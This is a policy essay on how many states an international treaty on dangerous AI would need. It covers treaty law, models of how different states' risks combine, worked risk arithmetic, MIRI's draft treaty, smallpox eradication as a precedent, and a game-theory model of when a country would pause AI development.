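# Who must join an AI treaty when one country can create most of the risk

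## How treaties gain members and how states' AI risks combine

Proposals for an international agreement on dangerous AI ask governments to accept legal limits on how developers in their territory build and use the most capable AI systems. Supporters worry about harms that would cross borders, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping a small group make a weapon of mass killing. Only a few countries could cause such harms today. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe a stark gap between the countries that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, and those that mostly use AI built elsewhere. The United States and China lead frontier development.

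An agreement could bind only the frontier states, which would need few signatures and would cover most of the present danger. Or it could take effect only once nearly every country has joined, because one country left outside might be enough to cause a catastrophe. How much each choice achieves depends partly on the law about whom a treaty binds, and partly on which of several ways the risks from different states combine.

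### How a state comes under a treaty

Each state must consent for itself to join a treaty. The rules for doing so are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The convention has 119 parties, according to United Nations records. Its reach extends beyond them because, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the basic rules of treaty law are customary law, meaning long practice that states accept as binding.

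Negotiators first agree on a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and representatives usually sign important treaties subject to ratification, which means their states are willing to proceed but have not yet consented to the obligations. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If a government signed a cap on the size of AI training runs and then rushed through a run far above the cap, other states could at least argue that it had breached Article 18.

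A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it through ratification. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs, though some governments never ratify. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is for states joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. A treaty may open accession to every state or only to a limited list, and if it has no provision for accession, a newcomer needs the agreement of the states already involved. The founders of a club, an agreement limited to a few states, therefore do well to decide while drafting it whether others can join later.

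A state that has ratified a treaty may not yet be bound by it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force, and so becomes legally binding, in whatever way its text provides. If the text doesn't specify how, the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. To avoid needing every state's consent, most multilateral treaties set a required number of ratifications, and some also require that certain kinds of state be among those ratifying. Such a clause is called a minimum-participation clause.

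Suppose that ten states negotiate an AI treaty that takes effect after six ratifications. The treaty does not require any laboratory to change what it does until the sixth state ratifies. It then enters into force for those six states, and a seventh state that ratifies a year later is bound from that later date. If the treaty did not specify a number, all ten states would have to consent, and any one of them could block it by doing nothing. A state is pivotal when its decision alone determines whether the treaty enters into force. Environmental and arms-control treaties have set very different conditions for entry into force, with very different results.

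Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly in writing. A treaty's rule may still come to bind outsiders as custom under Article 38, but only if states at large recognise the rule as law, which the members cannot bring about by decree. A holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement whose aims depend on its conduct, can therefore lawfully go on doing what the members have given up.

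### Membership is not coverage

A treaty's members are the states that have consented to be bound by it. Its coverage is how much of the dangerous activity it restrains. A treaty can have many members but little coverage, or the reverse.

The number of countries in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was a very poor guide to emissions, for several reasons. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a Resources commentary written after the Bali climate conference, complains that neither of the two largest emitters had to change its behaviour, since China was a party with no duty to cut emissions and the United States was not a party. Canada was a party with a limit, and exceeded it by more than 30%.

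A treaty can also cover risk from countries that haven't joined. A supplier state, one that controls a needed input to frontier AI such as advanced chips, might be able to restrain developers in a non-member country without that country's consent, though whether this would work for long is an empirical question. A treaty could also sign up 150 countries that train no frontier models and cover almost none of the risk.

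### Four ways contributions combine

How much danger remains at a given level of treaty coverage depends on how the conduct of different states combines. Economists worked out the ways contributions can combine for public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had traditionally assumed the total supply of such a good to be the sum of what individuals provide, but that this is only one of many possibilities.

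Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, only the total of everyone's contributions matters, as when friends bail out a leaking boat. Slowing climate change works the same way, because total emissions matter and their origin does not. The economist Scott Barrett calls such cases "aggregate effort" in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so an agreement can do without them.

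Sometimes the total is only as large as the smallest contribution, X = min(xᵢ). Hirshleifer compares this to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Barrett's example is disease eradication. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might have survived everyone else's efforts. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what smallpox can teach malaria campaigners, reports that a 1960 conference organised by the World Health Organization urged countries to synchronise their campaigns, for fear that they would keep reinfecting one another. Brazil and many African countries declined to start. Dedicated funding from 1967 helped bring countries in. This is a typical remedy when the weakest contributor determines the result, because the others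 have a reason to pay for its contribution.

When a family looks for lost keys, only one person has to find them, however little the others looked. This is the best-shot rule, X = max(xᵢ). Barrett's international example is deflecting an asteroid, which a single capable country could do, and would have strong reason to do, without a treaty.

Finally, under a threshold rule, contributions achieve nothing until they reach a critical level. If a car stuck in mud needs four people to push it out, three people pushing hard won't move it. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses this rule to model whether AI researchers will follow ethical norms. Each researcher who complies gives up part of an endowment. If the share of compliers in a group reaches a critical value, the group is safe. Otherwise, with some probability, everyone loses a fraction of what they hold, including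 the compliers. In the simulations, cooperation did best when groups were small, complying required little sacrifice, and people thought failure was likely to hurt them.

LaCroix and Mohseni compare their critical share to the ratification threshold in a treaty. The comparison is useful up to a point, but negotiators choose a ratification threshold, while the level of restraint needed to prevent a disaster is outside their control and may be unknown. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups contributed money to avert a catastrophe. In one version, the threshold could be as high as $132, so groups had to contribute at least that much to be certain of success. The experimenters worried that groups did not contribute enough to be safe.

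The combining rule also affects how tempting it is to free ride, or benefit from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under best shot. Under weakest link, a member that shirks loses the good too, because nobody else can make up for its missing contribution, whereas under best shot each member can hope that someone else will provide the good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules on players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

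If AI safety is a weakest-link problem, every state has good reason to do its part, provided that all of them want safety. A government that doubts the danger, or that expects to win a race and profit from it, may prefer not to do its part.

### Which rule fits AI

Different parts of AI safety probably follow different rules. A method for checking whether a model is deceiving its users may need to be invented only once, if the inventor shares it, which is close to best shot. Blomquist and colleagues similarly observe that advances in safety research tend to spread through the field, even where intellectual property rules slow them for a time. Restraint does not spread in this way, because one country's decision not to train a dangerous model does not directly stop another country from training it.

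The view that restraint is a weakest-link problem has strong advocates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people, concludes that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Who must join depends largely on which companies and governments count as "relevant", and on how likely any one outsider is to cause the disaster.

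A treaty can remove most of the risk of a catastrophe even if one country that could cause it stays out. Suppose each of five countries could destroy the world, but each has a similarly small chance of doing so. The total risk is roughly the sum of those chances, so binding four of the countries removes most of it.

### The arithmetic of independent risks

Let pᵢ be the probability that state i causes a catastrophe over some fixed period. It avoids doing so with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the states' risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one makes a catastrophe from another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them avoid it is the product of those terms. The chance that at least one catastrophe happens is therefore

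total risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means "multiply together for every state". With two states this works out at p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term is the overlap, the chance that both fail, which a plain sum would count twice. When the risks are small the overlap is tiny: two states at 4% each give 7.84%, against a sum of 8%. Risk is then nearly additive, and each state that joins and complies removes roughly its own share.

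The same formula behaves quite differently at high levels of risk. If five states each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 97%. Binding one state lowers it only to about 94%, while binding the fifth, once the other four are in, lowers it from 50% to zero. Most of the benefit comes from the last members to join, which is what people mean by a weakest link. So supporters of a small club and supporters of near-universal membership disagree partly about how large pᵢ is for the countries that would be left out.

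Independence between states' risks is a strong assumption. If several countries train their models by the same method and that method has a hidden flaw, their failures will tend to occur together. If the individual risks stay the same, total risk can then be as low as the largest of them. In that extreme case, two states at 4% each would carry a joint risk of 4%, and binding only one of them would not reduce it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates catastrophe by pathway (a system acting against human wishes, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure) and does not assume that the pathways are independent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, argues that there are several credible independent risks, which raises the chance that at least one comes about. Both papers divide risk by kind of failure rather than by country, but the same arithmetic applies.

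A treaty can also change the pᵢ. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition gives AI companies a reason to spend less on safety and more on speed, at least where being first brings a real advantage. If states behave similarly, a treaty that slows the leaders might let outsiders slow down too, or it might persuade an outsider that it can now take the lead. Climate agreements also risk increasing the harm done by outsiders, since heavy industry may move its production to countries that have accepted no limits.

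### A worked example: five invented states

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for real countries. Five states carry independent risks of 4%, 4%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. These add up to 10%, and the formula gives a combined risk of about 9.7%. Suppose a treaty binds the two largest and, for simplicity, cuts their risk to zero. The total falls to about 2%, a reduction of roughly four-fifths. If the other three states then reach the leaders' earlier level of 4% each, total risk rises to about 11.5%, which is higher than before the treaty.

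| Situation | Risk carried by each state | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, present shares | 4%, 4%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 9.7% |
| Treaty binds the two leaders | 0, 0, 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Treaty binds the two leaders, the other three catch up | 0, 0, 4%, 4%, 4% | 11.5% |
| No treaty, the other three catch up | 4%, 4%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 18.5% |
| Treaty binds three states, the other two catch up | 0, 0, 0, 4%, 4% | 7.8% |

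In the third row, the two-member treaty still lowers total risk by seven percentage points, since the same catch-up with no treaty would have brought it to 18.5%. But the treaty is no longer nearly enough. Total risk returns to its starting point of 9.7% once each of the three outsiders reaches about 3.3%, before they have fully caught up. Compliance also matters, because if the treaty cuts each leader's risk from 4% to only 1%, about 3.9% total risk remains on the day it takes effect, instead of 2%.

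The value of binding the small states changes most. Now, binding one of the 0.5% states in addition to the two leaders would lower total risk by half a percentage point, and a negotiator could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the concessions needed to win its signature. After catch-up, the same signature would lower total risk by 3.7 points. The right membership therefore depends on who creates the danger now and on how far and how fast outsiders can catch up.

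How quickly outsiders catch up matters because the percentages are risks over a period of time, taken here as any five years. If outsiders need fifteen years, a treaty between the two leaders keeps the risk at about 2% in each of three periods, which gives the members time to recruit others or make the technology safer. If outsiders need two years, because they can buy the chips and copy or steal the methods, the risk will return while the members are still setting up their inspections.

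## The case for near-universal participation

A treaty between the leaders mostly delays the danger if outsiders can catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an effective halt "must extend to all countries". MIRI is an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take a Chinese company about six months to catch up. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up too, probably in a couple of years. These estimates are based on the gaps between models in 2025, and the researchers admit that they don't know how far the best models are from superintelligence.

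How much a small outsider matters depends on how bad one failure would be. In the formula for total risk, pᵢ is the chance that somebody in country i builds superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that building it ends in catastrophe. MIRI's researchers start from a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the chance of catastrophe is close to one for any system built with methods like today's. On that view, pᵢ is roughly the chance that somebody in country i builds superintelligence, and small chances add up over many countries. If twenty countries stay outside a treaty and each has an independent 1% chance of building it within ten years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If only one superintelligence in ten would end in catastrophe, the risk from the same twenty countries is about 2%. MIRI's researchers would still call 2% far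 too high, since they think governments should not accept even a small chance of extinction.

MIRI's researchers compare their draft with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties and is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has so far survived those four failures, but the researchers think it would not survive one superintelligence, so a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed. Article I of their draft therefore goes further than the NPT. Each party must forbid superintelligence development on its own territory and must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent it in countries that have not joined.

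Scientists with less extreme views have also argued that a shared danger calls for global rules. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It warns that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. In the longer term, its signatories want an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause such a catastrophe. But they would begin with national safety authorities that coordinate with one another, which doesn't require every country to take part from the start.

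### Relocation

A ban inside a treaty's member states gives some developers a reason to work outside them, so twenty non-members with no AI industry could gain one. They would be a small worry if they didn't. Shipowners have long done something similar by registering their vessels in countries with lighter rules.

A frontier developer needs staff, chips, and the code and trained parameters of its models. Copying the files takes hours. Few people have the right skills (MIRI's researchers estimate thousands or tens of thousands), and they are mobile. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. Chips are the hardest to move, because a data centre needs a building, power and a supplier willing to sell.

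Still, a project need not be very large to break the rules. The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at about 40% of its rated speed, would finish such a run in roughly a month. The chips would cost about $31 million at the price MIRI's researchers give. A large number of countries could therefore host work that the members had banned. Such a run would not necessarily produce superintelligence, since developers have already trained models somewhat above the limit without disaster.

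Research in a country outside the treaty can weaken it even if nobody moves there. MIRI's researchers cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If scientists in one non-member country kept publishing better methods, a secret project anywhere could use them, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

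A laboratory that moved to a country outside the treaty would gain legal protection, because its host would have no duty to ban the work, report it or admit inspectors. Members could still forbid their own citizens and companies to do the work there, since international law lets a state regulate what its nationals do abroad. But they could not send police or inspectors without the host's permission.

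So far AI developers have moved towards the leading countries. Okolo and Raji report that the United States attracts the largest share of elite researchers. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. Developers currently have no ban to escape, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would behave under one. A large company that moved would lose customers and investors in the member countries. I expect that a few founders with money from a friendly government would be more likely to move.

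### The argument from legitimacy

Most governments that call for a universal agreement argue that the people who will live with AI's consequences should help make its rules. They don't rely on the danger from small outsiders. UN Secretary-General Guterres told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures, and he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later that month he told an audience in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

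The complaint about exclusion has some basis. Okolo and Raji observe that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. The excluded countries have begun to object. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister said that developing countries should not merely receive standards written by others, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In that year's debate, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022.

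China's government combines this argument with a claim about its right to develop AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asserts that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and favours talks within the UN on an international institution. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the UN the main channel for AI governance and said that it must not be reserved for wealthy nations. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

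China has an obvious interest here, since American restrictions on chip sales are the kind of obstruction its officials have in mind. VOA (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson again objected to closed, exclusive groupings when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's own practice is mixed. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that founded its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). That is far from universal, though Beijing could fairly answer that starting small does not exclude other countries if they may join. China has also agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue with the United States. When a reporter asked whether this marked a change of position, a spokesperson replied that the UN should remain the main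 channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*.

The argument from legitimacy requires that countries have a voice in making the rules, while the argument from risk requires that they be restrained. If everyone knew for certain that only the United States and China could ever build dangerous AI, MIRI's reason for covering every other country would disappear. Kenya and Bangladesh would still have as strong a claim to a say, because their people would bear the consequences. If instead every country could build it, and all of them trusted a small elected council to write fair rules, the demand for a say would be met, but each country would still have to accept the rules and be stopped from breaking them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives countries a voice but does not restrain them.

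The two arguments can also conflict. If a treaty stopped frontier development, each country's "equal right" to develop AI would only cover systems well short of the frontier, which is not what China's ministry or most developing countries are asking for. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing) first, while most other groups put safety first. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, lists environmental damage, bias, unemployment and the erosion of African values among the main risks. These are serious concerns, but negotiating over them would not necessarily produce a limit on training runs.

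### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox eradication is the best precedent for solving a weakest-link problem worldwide. Countries that had been free of smallpox for decades still had to vaccinate while it survived elsewhere, which gave them a direct reason to help pay for eradicating it.

According to the World Health Organization's history of the smallpox eradication campaign, the intensified effort of 1967 to 1979 cost about $300 million. Countries with smallpox paid roughly two-thirds of this, largely for staff, and the rest came from abroad. The organisation's special budget began at only about $2.4 million a year. The Soviet Union and the United States both worked on the campaign for a decade, although they were Cold War rivals. The Soviet Union, which had proposed global eradication in 1958, gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for a large programme in West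 and Central Africa.

To eliminate smallpox in the last countries, health workers learned to find each outbreak, isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone around them, which worked even where they could not vaccinate the whole population. In India, more than 100,000 workers searched house to house, and the government offered rewards to people who reported cases. India and Bangladesh had their last cases in 1975. Teams then followed the disease through Ethiopia, partly by helicopter and in areas where rebels were fighting the government. Ethiopia had its last case in 1976, but the virus had already crossed into Somalia, where an emergency campaign ended transmission in 1977.

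The countries that finished last were mostly short of money, staff, roads or peace. Donors can give money and staff to a government that wants the result, and that government has little reason to waste them or hide its progress. An unwilling government is much harder to help because it may take the payment and cheat, or ask for more each year, and outsiders have to check everything it reports. In 2003, for example, the northern Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine was harmful, and virus from the region then reinfected countries that had been free of it.

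AI has problems of both kinds. Some countries will lack the inspectors to keep track of chips on their territory, and others could supply them at modest cost. A government that expects AI to make it rich or militarily dominant has a problem of will, and the smallpox precedent is much less reassuring there. No country gained anything from having the disease at home, but the virus had potential value as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox for use in war, even though it had donated more vaccine than any other country. Frontier AI is economically valuable and a possible weapon, so for the leading states it is more like the weaponised virus than the disease.

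### Slowness, dilution and the veto

Universal negotiations take a long time. AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reports that UN members negotiated for nearly two decades before they adopted a treaty on marine life in the high seas in June 2023. The treaty reached the required 60 ratifications only in September 2025. If the next country could catch up with the leaders in a couple of years, an AI treaty at that pace would come far too late. The UN has moved faster on AI, holding its first Global Dialogue less than two years after governments asked for one in 2024. But the Dialogue is for discussion, and iTnews notes that it is not meant to produce a treaty.

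Universalists can reply that the high seas treaty needed only 60 ratifications, less than a third of the UN's 193 members. Every state could help write the text, and the willing ones did not have to wait for the rest. This only partly answers the objection, because most of the delay came before there was a text to ratify. Fear might make governments move faster. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), quotes a warning by the UN's scientific panel that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", but similar warnings did not hurry the climate talks much.

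A second worry is that a treaty acceptable to every country will impose only weak obligations. Natorski's account gives this some support, since the international AI commitments he studies are mostly soft law, which does not legally bind states. But the NPT is almost universal and still imposes a firm duty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's researchers modelled their draft on this bargain. Countries with no frontier laboratories would give up an option they have not used, which is easier than closing an industry.

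Governments have also told the UN that they want capacity-building in exchange. Rich states can provide it, and China is already offering it. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. But skills and computing power also bring a country closer to the frontier. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI bargain would therefore have to favour finished services, such as disaster warnings or medical tools, over large numbers of uncontrolled chips.

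The most serious objection is that requiring every country to ratify gives each one a veto, so the least willing government can demand whatever it likes in return for its signature. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. Universalists sometimes answer that a country able to build superintelligence has a veto whatever the treaty says, because it could ruin the agreement from outside. That is true of such a country, but a universal ratification rule would give the same power to nearly 200 governments, most of which could not threaten anyone with AI today.

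The least willing state may be a large one. The Straits Times reports that President Trump dismissed AI risks as a "hoax" and told the UN that they were vastly overblown. A reluctant frontier AI state would be a problem for a treaty of any size, so the added drawback of requiring every state to join is that it gives all the others a veto too.

### Members or coverage

The argument from risk does not show that every state must join the treaty. MIRI's researchers want a halt that reaches every country, but they would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. They believe this coalition could bring other potential developers into the agreement, or else suppress their AI development until it posed no threat. If suppression worked, the halt would be global even though some states had not joined the treaty.

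Smallpox eradication likewise required somebody to stop the virus in every place where it circulated. The members of the World Health Organization had voted for eradication, but their resolutions were recommendations, and no treaty obliged any country to vaccinate. The People's Republic of China had stopped the disease at home by the mid-1960s, years before it took its place in the organisation in 1972.

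A government that has consented to the treaty can register the chips on its territory, pass laws that its own courts enforce and let inspectors in. Without its consent, outsiders have to rely on export controls, sanctions or force, and these can lapse when a coalition loses interest. A country with no frontier developer could have fairly light duties, mainly hosting no banned work and reporting large collections of chips. So there is a good case for inviting every country early and making it easy to join, even if the treaty takes effect before they all do.

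The argument from legitimacy requires that countries have something close to membership, or at least a real part in the negotiations. On that view, the worst outcome for a country is to be covered by the treaty without being a member. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members deny such chips to everyone else. A non-member would lose access even if it had no part in writing that rule.

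## The case for a small club of frontier states

A treaty between the United States and China would need only two ratifications and would bind the governments that host most frontier developers. Supporters of a small club think it would be worth having even if every other country stayed out at first, because adding countries that are still far behind would reduce risk only a little more, as in the invented example of five states.

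Frontier AI also depends on very few suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A few governments could therefore restrain most of the dangerous activity, provided the supplier states cooperate.

### Speed and inspection

Small groups have fewer disagreements to settle. Two governments have one relationship to work out, ten have 45, and the UN's 193 members have more than 18,000. In 1922, after about three months of talks, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, which required scrapping dozens of large warships. They wanted to end an expensive shipbuilding race, and no other country had a navy big enough to undermine the agreement.

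Two governments can still take a long time to agree. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and the Soviet side broke off the talks for more than a year. An AI treaty between the United States and China might take just as long. The argument from speed is only that adding more parties would probably make the negotiations longer.

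Keeping the club small helps most with inspection. START I gave each side detailed data about the other's missile sites and led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. MIRI's draft would require something comparable inside data centres. Before any training run of more than 10²² operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site, check that the code used only approved methods, and approve the run in writing. A company would resist showing its code to one foreign government, and would resist far more if 190 governments could send inspectors. The code also contains what an outsider needs to catch up, so letting every country inspect it could spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

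Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem from 2007, testing how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one. Universalists can reply that most countries need not send their own inspectors, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities on behalf of the NPT's members. But IAEA inspectors mainly keep account of nuclear material and do not need to see weapon designs, whereas inspectors checking a training run may have to read the code.

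### A closed club or a core that grows

The founders of a small club may intend to keep it closed permanently, or they may use it to write rules that other countries will adopt later.

American and Soviet arms treaties were closed to other countries. No new member can join a closed treaty and veto its decisions, and each existing member knows exactly whom it has to watch. President Trump seemed to have something similar in mind for AI in November 2026, when he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

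A closed club has no good response when an outsider catches up. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, but American officials had also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, was building many missiles with those ranges.

MIRI's researchers defend starting with a core group of states that admits others over time. The general argument comes from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who used a formal model in 1998 to compare ways of building up an international agreement. If the states that most want cooperation begin alone, they can set strict rules and admit others as they become willing to accept them, whereas reluctant states would weaken the rules from the start if everyone wrote them together.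 A newcomer with an equal vote could still weaken the rules after joining, so the founders also have to decide how much say to give it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that any country could join but that the United States and China would control. They would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system day to day. It acts only by consensus, so either country can block a proposal. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions on its own. Council members pay for the regular budget.

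Other parties have much less say. The council can invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. Any party may recommend an amendment, but the council does not have to adopt it. All parties may attend a review conference every three years. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them. By default under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, but this treaty provides otherwise. A country that joined under one limit on training could therefore be bound by a lower limit that it had opposed.

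The researchers propose this because the rules may have to change quickly. If scientists found a way to train powerful models with much less computing, the old computing limits would suddenly allow too much. The head of the technical body could tighten them at once for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. A body of 190 governments with vetoes could hardly work at that pace. But because the council decides by consensus, any member can block a tighter limit as well as a looser one. If the United States and China fell out over Taiwan, either could stop the council from lowering a limit that had become too high to be safe.

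The draft allows the council to expand, and its researchers expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI might join it. But MIRI's summary describes the council as the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". So the treaty starts with a core group and grows, though the council in charge of it might stay closed.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have trouble signing an AI treaty, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. MIRI's researchers suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

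The researchers do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a path in five stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and both countries begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries can begin to report their own data centres in the same format. In the third stage, the two governments negotiate binding limits and test inspections on each other, and these tests supply the procedures for a wider treaty. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage, and the time gained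 is used in the fifth to solve the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.

Arms control has often developed this way, but the early stages leave training unrestricted. If those stages took as long as START I, companies in other countries would have years to catch up before the treaty limited anyone.

### When the leader would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that pausing can be in a country's own interest. Critics of a moratorium argue instead that a country will keep racing whatever its rival does, because stopping alone means losing. The paper's model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. One of them eventually builds superintelligence. The result is safe if the winner paused, but if the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure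 based on surveys of AI researchers.

A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0, if losing costs nothing, to 1, if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both countries C, which can be larger than the prize. The leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the leader races while the laggard pauses, its chance of winning rises to a higher value, P_R. Suppose the laggard is willing to pause. The condition for the leader to pause too can then take this form:

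P_R × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P_R − P),

where s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. The left side is the expected loss from racing, and the right side is the gain from a better chance of winning. Take two evenly matched rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and brings a 12% chance of catastrophe. Pausing is then better if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

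The paper's formulas also give the lowest C at which each country would pause for larger leads, and for a rival that races.

| Lowest C at which a country pauses | Even rivals | Leader wins 88% | Leader wins 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any | any |
| Leader, even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 | any |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Laggard, even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

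If two evenly matched rivals both put C at 5, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. With a clear leader and a C of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, races. Both pause if C is high enough, and both race if it is low. The value of second place matters too. If W were 0.7, so that a safe loser still got 30% of the prize, the first threshold for evenly matched rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

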